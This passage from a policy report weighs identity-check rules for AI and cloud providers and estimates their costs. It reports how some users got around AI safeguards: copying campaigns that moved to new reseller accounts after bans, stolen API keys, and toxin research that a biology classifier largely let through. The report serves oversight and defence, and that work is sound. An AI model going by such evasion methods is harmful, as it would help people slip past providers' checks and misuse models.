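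The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which would be normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. It then used network records, other technical data and, in some cases, information from firms that had seen the same users to trace the campaigns to particular companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies after the bans. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another group.

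An end-user rule would probably have made copying on this scale harder. A reseller would need 20,000 convincing identities instead of 20,000 email addresses, and a provider could look for the same person appearing twice. But criminals can acquire verified accounts too. Anthropic describes a group that got past identity checks at other online businesses and stored the approved accounts for later use.

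Checking resellers might have exposed some of the companies behind them. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. An ownership check could have uncovered the connection if the shell company had applied to become an authorised reseller. A permit-holder rule would do little about resellers that never apply, unless the provider also checks ordinary business customers.

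Moonshot's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, also makes "end user" hard to define. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An end-user rule would have required someone to identify those customers, since they were the ones ultimately using Claude, but checking their passports would not have uncovered Moonshot's plan to train on the answers.

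### Keys stolen from honest customers

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibited. Thieves had taken the keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group built software around the keys, gave others access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

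Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the first filing helped the company learn more about the network. It divides the network into people who made the tools, people who supplied access and people who generated images. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports that the network was disrupted but does not report a judgment on the claims.

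Microsoft already required customers of this service to meet eligibility criteria and provide accurate names, locations and contact details. The companies whose keys were stolen may well have done everything correctly. Their customer records led Microsoft to the victims of the theft, but it was other members of the network who knew the thieves' identities. Some of those members later emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

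Probably neither a permit-holder check nor an end-user check would have stopped this. Even if every customer had supplied a passport for every employee, the thieves could still have sent requests with a stolen key. An end-user rule could help only if each request also had to carry proof that a checked person had sent it. That requirement would be a login security measure, like OpenAI's rule that GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

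Attackers have since come to use stolen keys regularly. According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. People linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief's activity appears under the key owner's name, so a provider that relies too heavily on its customer records could cut off or report the victim.

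### Identity checks and behavioural monitoring

Journalists uncovered the two chip cases, and Anthropic and Microsoft found the other three by noticing what accounts were doing. None of the five came to light because a user failed an identity check. The same was true of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations.

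Monitoring can act too late because it starts after the user has access. The espionage group had already broken into several networks when Anthropic banned it. Monitoring can also miss people who use stolen access for ordinary purposes. Three of the users in Microsoft's complaint did not appear to have made any prohibited content, so a content filter would have had nothing to flag.

Some dangerous work looks the same as legitimate research. Anthropic's September account describes two toxin projects, both connected to state research programmes, that its biological safety classifier largely allowed. Both had medical uses as well as possible harmful ones. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where customers may be. It concluded that a classifier could not reliably detect intent in such work, and that the most capable biology features should go only to trusted users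 whose institutions it could verify. These projects support a tiered rule better than the five main cases do, because their content revealed so little about their purpose.

Anthropic also combines monitoring with identity checks. When its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require identification, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Most users never show a document because monitoring selects the accounts to check. The identity check could make it harder for a banned person to return under another name, but it would not help if that person had been using a theft victim's account.

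The record probably makes monitoring look better than it is compared with identity checks. Anthropic's espionage case and its February accusations both predate the document checks it introduced in April 2026, so those checks could not have stopped either. Someone who gives up when asked for a passport also leaves no incident for a company to describe. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its September examples because they were notable and novel, not typical. The table below is therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of identity failure is among all users.

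The last two columns are judgements about what would probably have happened if the accusations are accurate. In the chip cases, "permit holder" means the company supplying the computing power.

| Case | Identity failure | Who knew the user | Would a permit-holder check have stopped it? | Would an end-user check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Hidden beneficiary | The intermediary | No | No; it would have named the university, but access was lawful |
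| Megaspeed | Hidden beneficiary, allegedly | Megaspeed | Possibly, if it examined ownership and funding | Doubtful if Megaspeed did the checking |
| Espionage campaign | False identity, at least in the prompts | Nobody outside the group, as far as is known | No | Probably only delayed it |
| Copying of Claude | Mostly false identities, some hidden beneficiaries and stolen accounts | The resellers | Only where resellers sought authorisation | Probably reduced the scale |
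| Stolen Microsoft keys | Stolen accounts | Members of the network | No | No, unless each request proved who sent it |

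## What each rule would cost cloud and API providers

Customer checks would probably not have stopped most of the five misuse cases outright, so their cost matters. A company might accept a small gain in safety at $1 a customer and refuse it at $40. American officials published a detailed cost estimate for the checks in the January 2024 proposal on foreign customers of cloud providers. It covers companies that rent out computing power, not those that sell access to finished models, but some of its figures are useful for both.

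### The Commerce Department's estimate

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) expected its proposal to cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover or how many customers each would have to check. The low estimate includes 25 core providers, while the high estimate adds all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classes as telecommunications resellers. The department thought the rule would not affect most of these resellers because they do not resell cloud services.

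The table shows how the department calculated its totals. Hours are per firm doing the task, and the totals spread one-off costs over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate. The department used a 3 per cent rate for the bottom of its published range, which is therefore slightly lower than the total here.

| Task | Staff time per firm | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | 12 hours | $3,004 | $397,308 |
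| Writing an identification programme (once) | 80 hours | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new accounts | 20 minutes each, for 100 to 1,000 accounts a year | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programme | 36 to 312 hours a year | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying the programme | 13 to 29 hours a year | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules (once) | 130 hours | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
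| Handling reports on foreign resellers and customers | 28 to 80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

In both estimates, companies spend more on updating the written programme than on checking customers. A check costs $39, which is 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads.

The low estimate is hard to believe. It assumes that 20 firms would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 accounts for the whole American industry. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the world market for rented computing infrastructure at about $180 billion a year, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about two-thirds of it. Those three must open far more foreign customer accounts a year than the 300 the estimate allows them, particularly since the proposal also covered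 free trials.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also left several costs out of its assessment. The tables include staff time, but not identity-checking software, rebuilding a sign-up page or losing customers who give up on signing up. They exclude what foreign resellers would spend on their own checks, because foreign companies would bear that cost. The department could not say how many such resellers there were, since only the cloud providers knew. It could not quantify the benefits either, so the assessment does not show whether the rule was worth its cost.

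The U.S. Department of Commerce's estimate of the government's costs seems to contain a mistake. The department assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to about $1.02 million, but the department gives $409,200.

### Objections from industry and civil society

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) disputed these figures in detail. It represents cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized, which would have had to pay for the checks. The coalition points out that more than 17,000 American firms belong to the Census category for hosting and data processing, nine times the department's high estimate. The proposal would cover all of them only under a very broad reading, which the coalition was itself trying to prevent, so the number is better treated as a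 ceiling.

Its point about who needs checking is stronger. The proposal required identity checks only on foreign customers, but a foreigner can claim to be American, so a cautious provider would ask everyone for evidence, including the Americans the rule was meant to exempt. A tiered rule has a similar weakness if the tiers depend on something customers can lie about, such as nationality or occupation. It works better if the tiers depend on something the provider controls, such as access to a particular feature.

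The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, or roughly 13 to 115 times the department's $39. At $500 each, the 1.8 million checks in the high estimate would cost about $920 million instead of $71.5 million. But banks may spend that much because many of their customers are companies with complicated ownership. A student who rents one server and has a valid passport should be far cheaper to check. Checking the front company owned by a weapons maker could easily cost more than $39, since reading its ownership chart alone could take almost 20 minutes.

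The coalition also reports one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The member is unnamed and the estimate is unverified. The department's estimate is $9,440, but that covers only a manager's time. It leaves out the cost of hiring a vendor, connecting the vendor's software to the sign-up page and building secure storage for the results, all of which a web host that has never asked for a passport would have to do. Those costs could still be much less than $1 million.

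Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies, warned that providers would need entirely new compliance teams. The Chamber wanted the U.S. Department of Commerce to drop the checks or, failing that, to vary them by a provider's size, complexity, products and risk. The department had already rejected a complete exemption for small firms because attackers could use those firms instead.

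Both the Chamber and the coalition argue that money spent on identity checks would come out of the budget for detecting abuse. That would be a serious loss, because monitoring uncovered many of the published cases. The risk is greater at a small web host, where the same few people would do both jobs, than at Microsoft. Both groups also rely on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. But that conclusion is a judgement, since the committee said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs between ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones.

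Other trade groups had similar interests. SIIA (2024), a software and information association whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, expected evasion and higher costs, especially for small and medium-sized firms. BSA, another software trade group, asked the department to state clearly that the rule did not cover software services or platforms for building applications, which its members sell. Of the changes proposed, this was the most valuable to API providers, because it would probably have made clear that the rule did not cover access to a finished model.

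Microsoft and Google Cloud argued that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (2024). They appear to have said this in 2021, in an earlier round of comments on the Trump order.

Civil-society groups worried more about users than about companies' costs. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but objected to the reporting of subscribers' information. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as human-rights groups, raised concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, saw more promise in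 the proposal's exemption for providers with a good anti-abuse programme. It wanted the department to specify what such a programme must contain, allow time to build one, and follow a fair procedure before withdrawing an exemption.

The trade groups had reason to give high estimates, and the department had reason to give a low one for its own rule. None of the estimates include the harm to users whose passport images are stolen or who are wrongly refused service. Under an end-user rule, that harm could be greater than the provider's costs.

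### What each company would have to do

No American law sets out all three rules for AI, so the next table applies the steps of the 2024 proposal to each. It assumes that organisations building products on a model would need permits, and that whoever sells them access would check them. If only the model's developer needed a permit, a regulator could check that company, and no other company would have to check anyone.

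| Company | Permit-holder rule | End-user rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider renting out chips | Checks customers that offer models to others | Checks customers that use the chips themselves, and audits the rest | Checks every organisation; cannot normally see what users ask for |
| API provider | Checks its deployers | Checks its direct users, and checks deployers' users or audits the deployers | Checks every organisation, and users who seek a listed capability |
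| Marketplace reselling another company's model | Checks deployers that buy through it, and shows the developer that it did | Does the same for the users behind each deployer | Checks every organisation, and holds listed requests until somebody has checked the user |
| Small deployer | Supplies its own papers | Checks all its users, or pays someone to | Supplies its own papers, and checks users who seek a listed capability |

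An API provider with a thousand deployers can easily collect the information by asking for ownership papers when it negotiates each contract. The maker of a small coding app doesn't negotiate contracts with its users. Under an end-user rule, it would need a way to receive passport images, software to compare them with faces, and a check against sanctions lists. It would probably buy all three from a vendor, but it would still have to choose the vendor and be responsible for the results.

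Software cannot settle every verification. A person has to review cases such as a blurred passport or a user who shares a name with someone under sanctions. A large API provider can employ reviewers in several time zones, but at a small deployer the reviewer may also answer customers' emails. A tiered rule would send reviewers fewer cases, but those cases would be harder because the reviewer would also have to judge whether a user's reason for wanting a listed capability was convincing.

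The 2024 proposal would have required providers and foreign resellers to have methods for preventing anyone from sharing identity records with third parties, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). But a developer cannot properly audit a marketplace's checks without seeing some of the identity records, so an AI law would have to say whether a developer counts as a third party.

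Organisations need re-checking more often than people do, because their owners can change. The front company could have an honest owner when it signs up and be sold to the weapons maker a month later, whereas the lone user's identity stays the same even after his passport expires. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to make customers report changes of ownership. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought full compliance would be practically impossible, because much of this information is private. A provider can search company registers every year, but it will often have to rely on what the customer says about changes between searches.

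A large cloud provider could easily pay the civil penalty, which the coalition puts at up to $250,000 per violation, but a small deployer might not survive it. Steptoe, a law firm, adds that the department could have found a programme inadequate even if it met every specific requirement, because the programme also had to suit the provider's risks. Such a standard lets officials act against providers that comply only on paper, but it also gives honest providers a reason to collect more information than they need.

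### Passing the checks to deployers

A flow-down duty would let an API provider avoid collecting millions of passports, because each deployer would collect, verify and store its own users' identity information and do the first review. The provider would still have to judge whether each deployer's procedures are good enough, test whether the deployer follows them, and cut off deployers that don't.

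According to Gibson Dunn, the 2024 proposal would have given a cloud provider ten days to hand over a foreign reseller's identification programme. After receiving evidence that a reseller was not complying, the provider would have had 30 days to close its account unless the reseller fixed the problem. Resellers would have had 15 days to tell the provider about a foreign customer's large training run. The provider would then have had to report it to the department within 30 days of the transaction, which might have left only two weeks for its own enquiries.

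The duty to close an account started when the provider received evidence, and a provider that never audits its resellers will receive very little. The department could have inspected providers itself, which would have reduced their incentive to avoid finding evidence. An AI law could go further by specifying how many audits a provider must carry out.

An audit can check a sample of users. If the coding app has 5,000 users, the API provider could pick 50 at random and ask for their identity records. If the app's maker has skipped the check for one user in ten, the chance that all 50 records are in order is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If the maker has skipped only one user in a hundred, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. This kind of audit works only on careless deployers, because the front company could prepare 50 convincing records for people who do not exist.

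Audits also take time, which the U.S. Department of Commerce seems to have underestimated. It allowed each American provider 130 hours of staff time to explain the rules to its foreign resellers and help them set up their programmes, however many resellers it had. A provider with 1,000 resellers would have less than eight minutes for each. If each reseller needed 130 hours, the cost to that provider would be $15.7 million.

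A flow-down duty can therefore reduce the provider's costs while increasing the total cost. One API provider can build a single identity system for everyone. If 1,000 deployers each wrote their own programme, they would spend $9.4 million at the department's figure of $9,440 each, or $1 billion at the coalition member's figure of $1 million, before checking any users. Most would presumably share a few vendors and pay much less. Even so, some small deployers would close, or the provider might drop them to avoid the audits, much as banks have dropped small customers that cost too much to monitor.

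Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says resellers guard their customer lists because a supplier that knew the customers could sell to them directly. A cloud marketplace would have the same worry about showing its list to a model developer that also sells its own API. An independent auditor could inspect the records and tell the developer only whether the marketplace had passed, but someone would have to pay for the audit.

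### A worked example

Suppose an API provider has 1,000 deployers, which together serve 5 million end users. Checking a deployer costs $1,000. Checking an end user by software costs $1, and 2 per cent of end users also need a manual review, which costs $10. These figures are illustrative. The example counts the cost of the checks, whoever pays for them, but leaves out fixed costs such as building the system.

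Under the permit-holder rule, 1,000 checks at $1,000 each cost $1 million. Under the end-user rule, checking each user costs an average of $1.20 ($1 plus 2 per cent of $10), so checking 5 million users costs $6 million. A tiered rule that reaches 1 per cent of users costs $1 million to check the deployers and $60,000 to check 50,000 users, or $1.06 million in total.

If 1 per cent of user checks end in a wrongful refusal, providers would turn away 50,000 honest people under the end-user rule and 500 under the tiered rule. Under the permit-holder rule they would refuse no individual directly, but at the same error rate they would wrongly refuse ten deployers under both that rule and the tiered rule. With an average of 5,000 users each, those ten deployers serve 50,000 people, as many as would be turned away under the end-user rule. A provider that counts only the individuals it refuses would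 miss these users. The harm would probably be smaller in practice, because the users could switch to another product and the largest deployers are the least likely to have trouble with their paperwork.

Published figures can replace some of the inputs. The bank survey gives a range of $500 to $4,500 per check, which could apply to deployers if they resemble a bank's customers. The Commerce assessment gives $39 for a check by a staff member. Neither source gives a manual-review rate, an error rate or the price of an automated check on a consumer. AI companies could supply these from their own records.

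| Inputs | Permit-holder rule | End-user rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all illustrative | $1 million | $6 million | $1.06 million |
| Deployer check at $500 (bank survey) | $0.5 million | $6 million | $0.56 million |
| Deployer check at $4,500 (bank survey) | $4.5 million | $6 million | $4.56 million |
| Every check at $39 (Commerce), with no separate review | $39,000 | $195 million | $1.99 million |
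| 10,000 deployers instead of 1,000 | $10 million | $6 million | $10.06 million |
| 500,000 users instead of 5 million | $1 million | $0.6 million | $1.01 million |
| Tier reaches 90 per cent of users | $1 million | $6 million | $6.4 million |

The permit-holder rule remains cheaper at the sourced prices, although the gap becomes fairly small at $4,500 a deployer. At $1,000 a deployer, one deployer check costs as much as about 833 user checks, so the end-user rule is cheaper only when deployers average fewer than 833 users. The original example has 5,000 users per deployer. A provider whose deployers mostly build specialised tools for small offices might have 50 per deployer, and checking them would cost $60, compared with $1,000 to check the deployer.

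Lowering the price of automated checks would not make the end-user rule cheaper than checking deployers unless the software also sent fewer people to a reviewer. Even if the software cost nothing, manual reviews would still cost 20 cents a user, or $1 million in all, the same as checking the deployers.

These comparisons understate the cost of the end-user rule because they assume that nobody checks the deployers. Without those checks, the front company would get access, since its engineers all have valid passports. Adding deployer checks raises the cost of the end-user rule to $7 million, and it then always costs more than the permit-holder rule.

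The tiered rule is cheap only while the tier stays small. With the original inputs, it costs more than the end-user rule once it covers more than about 83 per cent of users. That could happen if the law listed whole models and most people wanted the newest one. If a detector instead selected 5 per cent of users, the rule would cost $1.3 million and lead to 2,500 wrongful refusals. A moderately inaccurate detector would therefore add little to the provider's costs, but its errors would matter much more to the people it selected.

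Customers who leave would add to all these figures. If 5 per cent of 5 million users abandoned the product when asked for a passport, the deployers would lose 250,000 people, five times as many as they wrongly refused. At an assumed annual profit of $20 from each, that would cost $5 million a year, nearly as much as the checks. Under a tiered rule with the same drop-out rate, the deployers would lose 2,500 people.

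### Several checks on the same person

The example counts each person once, but people use more than one product. The doctor might use the hospital's assistant at work, a writing app at home and a travel planner on her phone, all running on the same model. If each deployer had to check its own users, three companies would ask for her passport. With three products per person, the 5 million users would need 15 million checks, costing $18 million instead of $6 million.

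Repeating the check also gives honest people more chances to be wrongly refused. If each check wrongly refuses 1 per cent of people and the errors are unrelated, about 3 per cent, or nearly 150,000 people, would be wrongly refused at least once. But the errors would often fall on the same people, such as those with a damaged passport or a recently changed name. Fewer people would then be refused, but some of them would lose access to all three products.

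The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argues more broadly against such collection on consumers' behalf. The group calls itself independent and campaigns for consumer choice and innovation. Storing three copies of the doctor's passport would give thieves three places to steal it from, and the smallest deployer might have the weakest security.

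If the API provider checked her once, it would avoid the extra copies, but it would have to link each of her accounts to that check and could then see that she used all three products. A shared vendor could see this too. The digital credentials described earlier could solve this, because each deployer would learn only that she had passed. The law would have to let deployers rely on someone else's check, as banks sometimes can, and specify who was responsible if the check was wrong.

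### A service with a billion weekly users

A consumer chatbot with a billion weekly users can reach them directly, without deployers, so a permit-holder rule would add no customer checks. An end-user rule at $1.20 a person would cost $1.2 billion. A tiered rule covering 1 per cent of users would cost $12 million at the same rate, not counting any business customers.

The company would also need reviewers, who would face 20 million cases if 2 per cent of users required a manual review. At the department's rate of $118 an hour, $10 pays for about five minutes of review. At that pace, the cases would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 full-time staff. If each case took 20 minutes, the department's figure, the company would need over 3,300. In the survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites, 97 per cent of the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working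 on customer checks, so a very large AI company could probably hire enough reviewers. A smaller competitor with a popular free product might not be able to, which would help the companies that already dominate the market.

Wrongful refusals are harder to handle. If the company checked every user, an error rate of 1 per cent would shut out 10 million people, and if one in ten appealed, the company would have to hear a million appeals. The tiered rule would wrongly refuse 100,000 people, and the company could design its system so that they lost only the listed capabilities.

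A company could spread out the work by checking new users first and existing accounts over several years. Taking two years instead of one would roughly halve the number of reviewers needed. But existing account holders could keep using the service without identification until they were checked, and people planning to misuse it would have a good reason to open accounts before the rule took effect or to buy old ones.
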